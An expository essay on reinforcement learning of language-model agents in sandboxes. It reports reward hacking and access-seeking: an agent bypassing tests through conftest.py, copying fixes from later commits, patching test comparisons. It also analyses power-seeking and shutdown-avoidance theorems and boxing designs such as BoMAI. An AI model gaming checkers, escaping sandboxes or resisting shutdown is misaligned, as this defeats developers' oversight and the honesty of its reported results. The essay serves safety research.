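# Stateful Environments in Reinforcement Learning and the Instrumental Strategies Models Learn

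## Training on answers and training in an environment

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Developers of large language models first applied it to written answers, starting with chat replies and later adding solutions to maths and coding problems. They now also apply it to tasks in which the model works on a computer, where it runs commands, edits files or browses. A training setting in which the model's changes persist and can affect its later steps is called a *stateful environment*. It normally runs inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment in which the model is meant to stay.

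The developer usually rewards only the end result. A model working on a computer can often reach a good result in many ways, and some involve interfering with things the developer would rather it left alone, such as the tests that produce the score or a network block that makes the task harder. Theory and experiment can help determine whether training in such an environment teaches the model these methods, and whether it does so more than training on plain answers.

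### How a reward changes a model

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard setup as a loop in which an agent picks an action and the environment sends back an observation. The rule that picks the actions is the *policy*. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat that at first turns the heater on and off at random. Heating a cold room earns more reward than heating a warm one, so over many attempts the policy gradually shifts towards heating the room when it is cold.

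For a language model, the policy is the model itself. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of one) given the text so far. An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final score, and a *rollout* is the recorded sequence of the model's outputs, actions and observations in that episode. A *checker* turns the result into a reward. It can be an answer key, a set of software tests, a script or a judge. An *outcome reward* scores only the end result, not the steps that led to it. When a program checks the result, the training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

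Training then runs in a loop. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the open agent model ROME, divides each iteration into rollout, reward and training stages, after which the updated model produces the next batch of rollouts.

The simplest form of the update is an algorithm called REINFORCE. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of the field, describe it as raising the probability of actions that lead to high reward and lowering the probability of those that lead to low reward. For a rollout $\tau$ with reward $R(\tau)$, the change in the weights $\theta$ is

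$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \big(R(\tau)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make this rollout likelier. The number $b$ is a baseline, for instance the average reward the model gets on the task. A rollout that beats the baseline becomes likelier and one that falls short becomes rarer. (A popular variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, scores each rollout against others on the same prompt.)

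It helps to look at what $p_\theta(\tau)$ contains. Lambert writes the probability of a rollout as a product of the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

When we differentiate the log-probability of a trajectory with respect to $\theta$, the terms that describe the environment vanish because they don't depend on the weights. This leaves a sum over the model's own actions, $\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, so the update needs no description of how the computer works. The update also doesn't distinguish a command that lists a directory from one that deletes a test file, since both are tokens that came before a reward.

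Reward can only strengthen behaviour that turns up in some rollout. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building startups for a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, and were told that a usable task needs about one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in a coding environment. The starting model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best conventional training run ended at a 64% success rate, with no learning signal from the problems that the model never solved. The paper's own method, which makes the model write out varied strategies before it acts, reached 73%, so the limit is not fixed. Unwanted behaviour is limited in the same way, since a trick for beating the checker has to occur at least once,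 by luck or from something the model picked up in earlier training, before reward can make it common.

### One step or many

Statisticians call the simplest kind of decision problem with rewards a bandit, after the slot machine. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner sees a situation, picks one action, collects a reward and moves on to a new situation that its choice did not influence. An *answer-only task*, in which the model writes one response, receives a score and stops, fits this description almost exactly, with the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. As Lambert notes, the prompts come from a dataset, and what the model writes for one does not determine the next.

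An agent's task has a different shape. Zhang and colleagues put the two side by side:

| | Answer-only task | Agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| States | One, the prompt $s_0$ | Many; $s_t$ changes over time |
| What the model sees | The whole prompt | An observation $o_t=O(s_t)$, often only part of the state |
| Actions | Text | Text, plus actions on tools or on the environment |
| What follows an action | The end: $P(s_1\mid s_0,a)=1$ | A new state: $s_{t+1}\sim P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ |
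| Reward | One score $r(a)$ | $R(s_t,a_t)$: a score on completion, sometimes also scores for partial progress |
| Training maximises | $\mathbb{E}[r(a)]$ | $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\big]$ |

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The agent's task is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only some of the state and has to infer the rest. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) define these terms for software repair in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. The hidden state is the whole file system, the source code and the running processes. An observation is a command's output and exit code. Since no single observation reveals the whole state,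 the model chooses each action from the full history of earlier actions and observations.

Writing a long answer can also be formalized as a many-step problem, because a model writes one token at a time. *From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) defines a decision process in which the state is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old text with the new token added to the end. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same construction, with the reward arriving only at the end of the text. But the environment gives the model no new information between tokens. *REBEL* (2024) explains that when every transition is deterministic, the actions determine the state, so nothing is lost by treating the entire response as a single action in a bandit problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that, in practice, the learner has no environment dynamics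 to explore.

A model trained on answers can still take preparatory steps within an answer, such as proving a lemma or checking its arithmetic, and training can reinforce both habits. But these steps consist of text and affect only later text. The checker is the only thing outside the text, and the model can influence it only through the answer it submits. The model can still cheat, since a confident essay may fool a judge, but it can't break into anything.

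### Five kinds of task, from an answer key to lasting changes

Real training tasks fall along a spectrum rather than into two categories. At one end are maths problems with an answer key. Barber and Denain remark that most maths problems need no environment, since the model uses no tools.

The next case is a program that the model submits once for the checker to run. The program may write files, but the model has already finished and never has to deal with the consequences. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's sandbox platform, which has a separate service for such short stateless jobs. The service runs them in ready-made containers (lightweight isolated systems) and then cleans up as best it can. Even repairing a large code base can take this form. Golubev and colleagues cite an earlier system, SWE-RL, in which the model writes a complete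 patch in one pass. A comparison between maths and coding is therefore a poor substitute for one between training on answers and training in an environment.

With read-only tools, the model can look things up before it answers. Barber and Denain mention a clone of a Bloomberg terminal, where the task is to find the growth rates of a list of companies. This task has many steps and partial observation, so it is a POMDP by the survey's definition, but the model's queries don't change the data. Zhang and colleagues distinguish actions that acquire information from actions that modify the environment, but their two-column comparison puts both in the same column. That distinction matters more than the number of steps for whether models learn to tamper with things.

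Huang and colleagues stress that in a sandbox with writable files, file edits, newly installed software and running services all persist from one command to the next. An early action can therefore expand or limit what later actions can do. If the model has access to anything that determines its score, an early action can change that too.

The last kind of change is *persistent state*, which outlasts the episode. Training systems mostly try to prevent it. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents that starts every trial in a fresh sandbox. Fresh sandboxes take time to build, however. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service, which can reuse the containers in which it grades patches. The usual commands for resetting a code repository do not restore the whole machine, so the service records a baseline of installed packages, home directories,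 processes and other items that graders tend to disturb. After each grading, it restores that baseline or deletes the container. It reuses each container at most eight times. A change to anything outside the baseline could still carry over and affect the score of an unrelated rollout.

### One repair, from issue to reward

Golubev and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to fix bugs in Python projects. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, rose from 11% to 39%. About 9 points of that gain came from a first round of ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. They print one small task in full.

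The task concerns DeepChem, an open-source library. A user had replaced a block of data with a shorter one and found that `get_shape()` still returned the old size, ten rows instead of nine. The model gets a container with half a processor core, 2 GiB of memory and a snapshot of the project from before the fix. Its first observation is the user's report. It can run shell commands, search and open files, replace lines of code, and end the episode with a `submit` command.

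The system prompt recommends that the model first explore the project, then write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source, and run the script again. It lets the model install missing packages and repair a misconfigured environment, but forbids, in capital letters, changing the existing tests or adding to them. The model has 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second.

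The patch then earns a reward of 1 if it passes the task's tests and 0 if it does not. The DeepChem reward depends on a single test, which builds a ten-row dataset, removes a row and checks that the answer is nine. The task record lists no older tests that must keep passing. The reference solution adds one line of code. A length penalty reduces the reward, rising from zero at 10 actions to a full point at the turn limit. In the first stage, a correct fix after 25 actions therefore earns 0.5, and passing in fewer actions earns more.

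Where the tests run matters. Yan and colleagues explain that the trainer in the Amazon system extracts the model's changes as a patch, applies the patch in a second sandbox that the model never worked in, restores the official tests and runs them there. It leaves test-configuration files out of the patch because an earlier agent had bypassed the tests using one of these files, `conftest.py`, which Python's usual testing tool loads automatically. The design treats the trainer and the graders as trusted but not the code that the model writes, although that code runs with administrator rights inside its container.

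Network rules also limit what a sandbox can reach. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a sandbox may reach PyPI, the public store of Python packages, but not npm, its JavaScript counterpart. These limits can fail even when a model does nothing to get around them. When Yan and colleagues tested six containers labeled as cut off from the internet, all six reached it, because only a patched version of the software installed the blocking rules. Amazon's service now applies the label only if it also installs those rules.

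### Four terms for what a model does along the way

An *instrumental strategy* is an action a model takes to make later success more likely, rather than because the task specifies it. The DeepChem user wants a correct row count. Installing a missing package doesn't directly produce that count, but it lets the model run the code. Most instrumental strategies are similarly dull and useful. *Instrumental competence* is skill at the permitted ones, such as installing a dependency or reading logs, and developers train agents largely to get it.

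*Access-seeking* is trying to gain information, permissions or resources that the task did not grant. In coding, the standard example is finding the fix in the project's own history. A repository may contain a later commit (saved version) that includes the fix, and a person Barber and Denain interviewed described models that check out such commits. *SWE-Master* (2026), on an open-source coding agent, lists "git hacking" as a risk that its environments must guard against. *LEGO-RL* hides the history while the agent works.

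*Reward hacking* is getting a high reward without doing the intended task, and the `conftest.py` episode is a plain case.

These terms overlap, but either can apply without the other. A model that copies the fix from a future commit has both sought access and hacked the reward. A model that reaches npm through an unguarded route and then fixes the bug honestly has only sought access. A model can also hack the reward using only its ordinary permission to edit source code. For example, a patch that subtracted one row after every replacement would pass the DeepChem test but leave the library wrong for everyone else.

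A command alone is often not enough to classify a model's behaviour. Fetching a package shows competence if the task's rules allow it and is access-seeking if they don't, so anyone counting access-seeking in rollouts first needs to know what each task permitted.

A model's reasons are even harder to identify, because a rollout records only actions, and whether a strategy is instrumental depends on why the model uses it. A model that installs the same package in every episode out of habit can leave the same logs as one that installs it only when it helps. One way to avoid this problem is to analyze the task instead of the model, by asking whether control over a given variable would help an agent obtain its reward. If it would, theorists call this an *instrumental control incentive*.

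## When a task gives an agent a reason to control its surroundings

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the instrumental control incentive using a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows mark which parts of a task can affect which others. Sometimes the arrows alone show that an agent could gain nothing by controlling some part of its surroundings, however it was trained.

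### Drawing a task as a diagram

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. *Decision nodes*, drawn as squares, are the agent's choices. *Reward nodes*, drawn as diamonds, are the quantities the agent maximises (the literature mostly calls them utility nodes). *Chance nodes*, drawn as circles, are everything else, such as a file, a test result or a user's opinion. An arrow from one node into a chance or reward node means that the first can causally affect the second. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent sees the value of the node at the arrow's start before it chooses.

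Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, because users click on what interests them. It also affects users' opinions, which affect clicks. The designers want the system to use only the direct effect. But more emotional users may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong feelings could earn more clicks.

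The formal definition isolates that second route. Take a task with a single decision, let $\mathcal{U}$ be the total reward and let $X$ be the variable in question, here the user's opinions. Write $X_d$ for the value $X$ would have if the agent made some particular decision $d$. Then $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the reward when $X$ takes that value and everything else follows from the decision the agent actually makes. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$, given what the agent observes ($\mathbf{pa}^D$), if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

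$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U}\mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big]$$

Suppose the recommender showed users the click-maximising posts, but their opinions were what they would have been after a week of bland ones. If this changes the expected number of clicks, the recommender was getting some of its clicks by changing users' opinions.

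The definition excludes side effects. If the best posts all happen to be videos, every optimal policy drains the user's battery, but the agent has no incentive to control the battery as long as it has no effect on clicks. The definition also excludes things that would be useful to control but that the agent cannot influence, such as the opinions the user held before seeing any posts.

### What a path proves

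Checking the inequality directly would require all the probabilities. Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows alone settle part of the question. A diagram with one decision $D$ *admits* an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

from the decision, through the variable, to a reward node $U$.

The criterion is *sound*, meaning that if there is no such path, there is no incentive, whatever the probabilities are. The proof has two cases. If the decision cannot affect $X$, then $X_d$ is the same as $X$ and the swap changes nothing. If $X$ cannot affect the reward, the swap changes $X$ but not the reward.

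The criterion is also *complete*, meaning that for any diagram with a path, some choice of probabilities creates an incentive. No test that looks only at the arrows could therefore rule out more cases. A path does not guarantee an incentive, though, because an arrow only shows that one thing *can* affect another. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can for this reason rule out an instrumental goal but never establish that one exists.

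The method also cannot rank incentives by strength. It requires the causal structure to be known, which is a serious limitation for sandboxes. A diagram based on the labels of Amazon's supposedly offline containers would have lacked the arrow representing their network access. Diagrams are also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, and an agent that can install software or start a server can change those relationships itself.

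The theorem covers a single decision, while a coding agent may make 80. One solution is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision. Another is to analyze one action at a time and assume a policy for the rest. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes the second approach and assumes that later actions come from the policy the agent currently expects to follow.

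### A fixed key, a shared process and editable tests

In a maths problem with an answer key, the model writes a response, a program extracts the final answer, and the reward depends on whether that answer matches the key. Someone wrote the key beforehand, so no arrow leads from the response to the key, and by soundness the model has no incentive to control it. Rewriting the key would be very useful to the model, but the task gives it no way to do so. The extracted answer does lie on a path to the reward, as the developer intends.

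Now suppose that the model writes a program, and the checker loads it into the same running process as the tests. The diagram contains the path

$$\text{program}\to\text{state of the process}\to\text{verdict}\to\text{reward}$$

The state of the process includes the functions that compare the program's results with the expected ones. A submitted program could replace such a function with one that always reports a match, or it could end the process with the exit code for success before any test runs. The program can therefore interfere with the checker even though this is still an answer-only task. The developer can prevent this by running the program in a separate process and comparing only its printed output, provided the two processes share nothing the program can write to.

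An agent that can edit the test files has a similar path to the verdict through those edits, alongside the legitimate path through the source code. If the trainer restores the official tests before grading, the agent's edits no longer affect the verdict directly, but they can still affect what the agent does next. For example, an agent might add a print statement to a failing test, read the output and then fix the source code. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues observe that when every path from a variable to the reward runs through the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. Restoring the tests therefore removes the agent's reason to falsify them, though it still has a reason to edit them for information. The restoration has to cover everything that affects the verdict, including files such as `conftest.py`.

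The usual contrast between training on answers and training in an environment combines two differences:

| | No path to the checker | A path to the checker |
|---|---|---|
| One response | A maths answer with a fixed key | A program that shares a process with its tests |
| Many actions | Research with read-only tools, graded against a key on another machine | Code repair in which edited tests survive until grading |

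The top left and the bottom right differ in both the number of actions and access to the checker. If the second model cheats more, this comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

### Tampering with the reward

Interfering with a checker is an example of what Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call *reward tampering*. They distinguish two forms. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, for example by editing an assertion in a test file, or changes the feedback that trains the program. In input tampering, the agent corrupts the information the program receives, for example by planting a false log file for the tests to read.

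An agent can also score well on a poorly chosen reward without touching the reward process, and the paper treats this kind of gaming separately. The imaginary DeepChem patch that always subtracts one row is an example. The test runs exactly as written, so removing all access to the checker would not stop it.

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended task is to gather diamonds. At each step, the agent receives

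$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\text{diamonds in goal})+\Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\text{rocks in goal})$$

where each $\Theta$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. At the start the weights are the wrong way round, so rocks earn points and diamonds lose them. If the agent walks over the square marked as the user, the weights change to the intended values. Two other squares each flip one of the weights. An optimal agent flips the diamond weight to $+1$, leaves rocks at $+1$, and gathers both. The path runs from an early action, through the weights, to all later rewards.

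One remedy is to have the agent score its plans with its current reward function, so that changing the function later brings no benefit. But an agent that takes into account how a new reward function would change its own later behaviour has a reason to protect the current one, so in the grid it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that ignores this effect neither avoids the user nor touches the weights, and it gathers diamonds as intended. Both results rest on assumptions, such as the reward function having no effect of its own on the rest of the world, and both concern agents that plan by simulating the future. Ordinary outcome-reward training of a language model uses whatever score the checker returned, which puts it closer to the agent that flips the weights.

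Farquhar and colleagues propose a more general remedy. They call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as the physical implementation of a reward function. The agent trains on the reward its action would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it does under some default action. For a test file, a developer can produce this counterfactual by restoring the original file before grading. A user's opinions cannot be restored this way, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. Their method also removes only the incentive to manipulate the delicate part. The agent may still damage that part by accident, so they also require the delicate part to be robust to side effects.

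Developers can also isolate the process that computes the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to keep working indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses. This is a conjecture about future systems, and they offer no experiment to support it.

### What one step of access is worth

An agent may have reason to control many things besides the checker, such as a password, a directory of solutions or a faster machine. These raise the reward only if the agent then uses them.

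In an invented two-step task, the agent first chooses whether to get access to a directory of worked solutions, then produces its answer. Success earns 1 point and has probability 0.3 without access and 0.8 with it. If getting access carries no penalty, the best policy gets it and has an expected reward of 0.8. The definition compares this with the expected reward when the policy stays the same but the second step runs as if the agent had not obtained access. That reward is 0.3, which differs from 0.8, so there is an instrumental control incentive on access. If getting access carries a penalty of $c$ points, the agent still gains by getting it whenever $c<0.5$.

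The 0.8 takes for granted that the second step makes use of the directory. Let $u$ be the probability that it does. The chance of success after gaining access is then

$$0.3+0.5\,u$$

and access is worth $0.5u$. If the episode ends after the first step, or if the agent has no tool for opening the directory, $u$ is zero and access is worth nothing. In the diagram, the only path from access to reward runs through the second decision. An answer-only task has no second decision, so any access the response might gain comes too late for the model to use.

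There are two exceptions. If the agent uses its access to alter the checker, it doesn't need to act again, because the grader will run the altered test anyway. The agent can also submit a program that includes the later step, such as printing the contents of the solutions directory if it is readable. That program is a small policy that the model chose in a single decision.

The value of $u$ also changes during training. A model that rarely looks inside the directory, say with $u=0.1$, gains only 0.05 from access. Once it has learned to look nine times in ten, it gains 0.45. Learning to use access thus strengthens the pressure to seek it. The penalty for an extra action may be small in comparison. In the first stage of the DeepChem training, the length penalty grew by about a thirtieth of a point per action after the tenth. With that penalty, taking an extra action to gain access raises the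 expected reward once $u$ exceeds roughly 7%.

The calculation does not include whether the agent has permission, so an instrumental control incentive covers both instrumental competence and access-seeking. The numbers also come from only one task with one reward function. The power-seeking theorems address whether this kind of access helps an agent under most reward functions.

### Incentives that a learner does not find

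In the two-step task, the access and the success it leads to occur in the same episode, so the episode's reward reinforces both. But some changes raise reward only in a later episode. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this case. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour at above-chance rates given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. A learner that is too small, trained too briefly or unlucky may not pursue a revealed incentive.

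To find out what reveals an incentive, they built a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The reward depends on the last action and the current one:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The learners were *myopic*, meaning the algorithm credited each action only with its immediate reward. In this scenario, the designers want myopic behaviour, so a learner passes the test by defecting.

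Plain REINFORCE passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though the rewards had not changed and each learner was as short-sighted as before.

They traced this to two mechanisms. The first is that the selection step can optimise over a longer horizon than the learner does. When they replaced it with an outer layer of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over the last $T$ steps, cooperation appeared only for $T>1$. The second is a correlation and requires no foresight. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, failed in three of five runs with no outer layer, and cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in those runs. Averaged down the columns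 of the table, defecting earns 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the estimate for defecting should be higher. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous action mostly receives −1/2 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. Its estimates for the two actions can then stay close, and it sometimes settles on cooperating.

As a countermeasure, they rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that a competitor inherited the benefit of each cooperative move. This brought behaviour in the game close to the baseline, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. Rotation did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only with learners that had over 60% accuracy.

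These learners were tiny (the policy in the game has a single parameter), so we can't infer from the results how often a language model would do the same. The results do show that a short horizon in the update rule doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour when something else in the training process selects on outcomes.

The distinction also applies to persistent state. Suppose a rollout makes a change that Amazon's service fails to undo before it reuses a grading container, and the change makes later gradings easier to pass. There is an incentive to leave such changes, but the ordinary update credits the rollout only with its own score, and another rollout benefits. The incentive should therefore stay hidden, as with plain REINFORCE in the game. It could be revealed if the developer starts several training runs, gives each its own pool of containers, and keeps the run with the highest average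 score. Sharing one pool among all the runs would do roughly what the rotation did.

This protection would not cover two kinds of behaviour. First, a rollout that finds and exploits a useful leftover earns the reward itself, so training can teach a model to look for leftovers even if it never teaches the model to leave them. Second, a model can be rewarded for a change that helps in the current episode, such as altering a test setting, and that change can persist into the next episode as a side effect, without any long-term incentive.

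### An agent in a sealed room

A short horizon can also be a deliberate safeguard. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine it with a physical barrier in a theoretical design called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text to a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. Researchers have since tried versions of short horizons on language models.

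The argument for safety is that nothing the agent does to the outside world can raise the reward it is maximising. The agent maximises only the current episode's reward, and it cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then the episode is over and all its rewards are fixed. In the diagram, paths from the agent's actions through the outside world lead only to the rewards of later episodes, which it does not try to maximise.

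The argument does not cover influence inside the room. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent has a reason to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell whether they are. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They think such a threat would hardly be credible, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing after leaving.

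A harder problem is that the agent acts on a learned model of the world, which may be wrong in a way that experience never exposes. It might conclude that its reward is whatever number the operator types, or whatever number is in a certain memory cell. Both models make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the cell. But under the memory-cell model, the agent could get more reward by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that "nice" properties of a diagram don't guarantee that the agent will behave "nicely".

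Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, propose penalising models that need a lot of memory to represent what happens during an episode. They reason that tracking the outside world as well as the room takes more memory than tracking the room alone. They prove that with a severe enough penalty, the agent will probably end up with a harmless model and keep it. The proof assumes that the true world is among the models the agent considers, that harmful models need more memory, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. As evidence on memory, they report that across ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard, the networks that did well tended to be wider where the environment was larger, from 8 units for a pendulum to 1,600 for a difficult walking task. They call this evidence preliminary. It supports only the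 loose idea that larger environments take more memory, which is much weaker than the proof's assumption about harmful models.

BoMAI is also impossible to build as specified, since it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a language model in a container. The informal argument is more useful because a developer can check each of its conditions in a real sandbox.

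An open network connection breaks the condition that the agent cannot affect the outside world during an episode. The agent can send a request to an outside machine and use the reply before submitting, so the request can affect the reward through a later decision. In the invented two-step task, a website with the solutions would be worth the same half point as the directory. A sandbox that allows package downloads has such a connection by design. If the network also reaches the machine that stores the scores, the agent can affect its reward without a later decision.

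The timing of the reward also matters. BoMAI's rewards are fixed before the door opens, but a coding agent's tests run after it submits its work. If the tests run in the container where the agent worked, a background process that the model started earlier can still change files during grading. Grading in a second sandbox prevents this only if nothing the model left running can reach that sandbox.

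## What the power-seeking theorems show about trained agents

The power-seeking theorems concern agents whose environment we know but whose reward we don't, whereas an instrumental control incentive belongs to one task with a known reward. The theorems grew out of the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. According to the thesis, some things are useful for so many goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them even if their final goals differ. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists Bostrom's examples as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

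### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the thesis for Markov decision processes in which the agent sees the whole state and each state has a reward.

An agent starts at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, A. The right branch leads to a junction, from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. The agent stays permanently in whichever end state it reaches, and only the reward there counts. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, the highest is equally likely to be at A, B, C or D. Going right is therefore optimal with probability 3/4.

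The theorem does not need a probability distribution. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the largest reward at A, and 18 put it somewhere on the right. The set of all such rearrangements is called an *orbit*, and "most reward functions" in the theorem means most members of each orbit.

In general, suppose the long-run outcomes on one side of a fork include a relabelled copy of those on the other, and the two sides don't overlap. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger side as favour the smaller. In the example, swapping the rewards of A and B turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right, so the rearrangements favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right. The result holds for patient agents, which maximise their average reward over the long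 run. An agent that maximises only the next state's reward has no such tendency here, because A is as likely as the junction to have the higher reward.

They define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there onwards:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect when starting in $s$ with reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If the rewards in the example are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient, A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

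An action that leads to a state with more power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because for the others it is a detour.

The theorem applies to shutdown because shutdown is a single end state, like A, that the agent can never leave. In an environment with many other places to end up, most reward functions make it optimal for a patient agent to avoid shutdown. For the same reason, most reward functions on the states of the video game Pac-Man make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, although few of them resemble the game's score.

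### Training procedures that rewards can redirect

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but the counting argument does not require optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that it requires only that the agent's decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that rearranging its input can redirect its choice.

Suppose that whenever an assignment of rewards sends the agent left at the fork, to A, swapping A's reward with that of B, C or D sends it right instead. Each assignment that leads left then has three partners that lead right. If no partner is counted twice, at least three quarters of the assignments lead right, ignoring ties. The original theorem guaranteed only half.

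Even a crude procedure can meet the condition. For example, a procedure that ignores the rewards and picks an end state at random meets it, and goes right three times out of four. A procedure that always goes left does not meet the condition, because no change to its input can make it go right.

It also matters whether the rewards attach to individual moves or to later outcomes. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible opening moves. Suppose only one keeps the player alive. If each move carries its own reward and the agent takes the best one, four fifths of the rearrangements of the rewards favour a fatal move. If the rewards attach to later outcomes, most rearrangements favour survival. Outcome rewards in a sandbox are closer to the second case.

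A learning algorithm takes a reward function and produces a trained policy. Whether changing the rewards can redirect the policy depends on how well the algorithm explores. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward placed outside that room could get it to leave. Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for exploration, should be much easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce power-seeking agents. Exploration also limits how far rewards can redirect language models.

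### Goals that fit the training data

An agent may also learn a goal that differs from its training reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) addresses this with the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both belong to the set. An agent that has learned to reach the end ignores the coin when a tester moves it elsewhere.

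The agent then faces a state it never visited in training, where one action shuts it down. The training data don't constrain the rewards of unseen states, so rearranging those rewards always gives another goal compatible with the data.

Consider a goal that makes shutdown optimal. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward once, but it can return again and again to certain other states. If the agent is patient enough for the repeated visits to add up to more than one, shutdown must have a higher reward than any of these states. Swapping its reward with that of one of them then makes it better to keep running. With $n$ such states, every goal that favours shutdown has $n$ different partners that favour avoiding it. The share of compatible goals that lead the agent to avoid shutdown is therefore at least

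$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

One such state gives a half, and nine give 90%.

The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, a high discount factor, no negative rewards, and that the agent cannot get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

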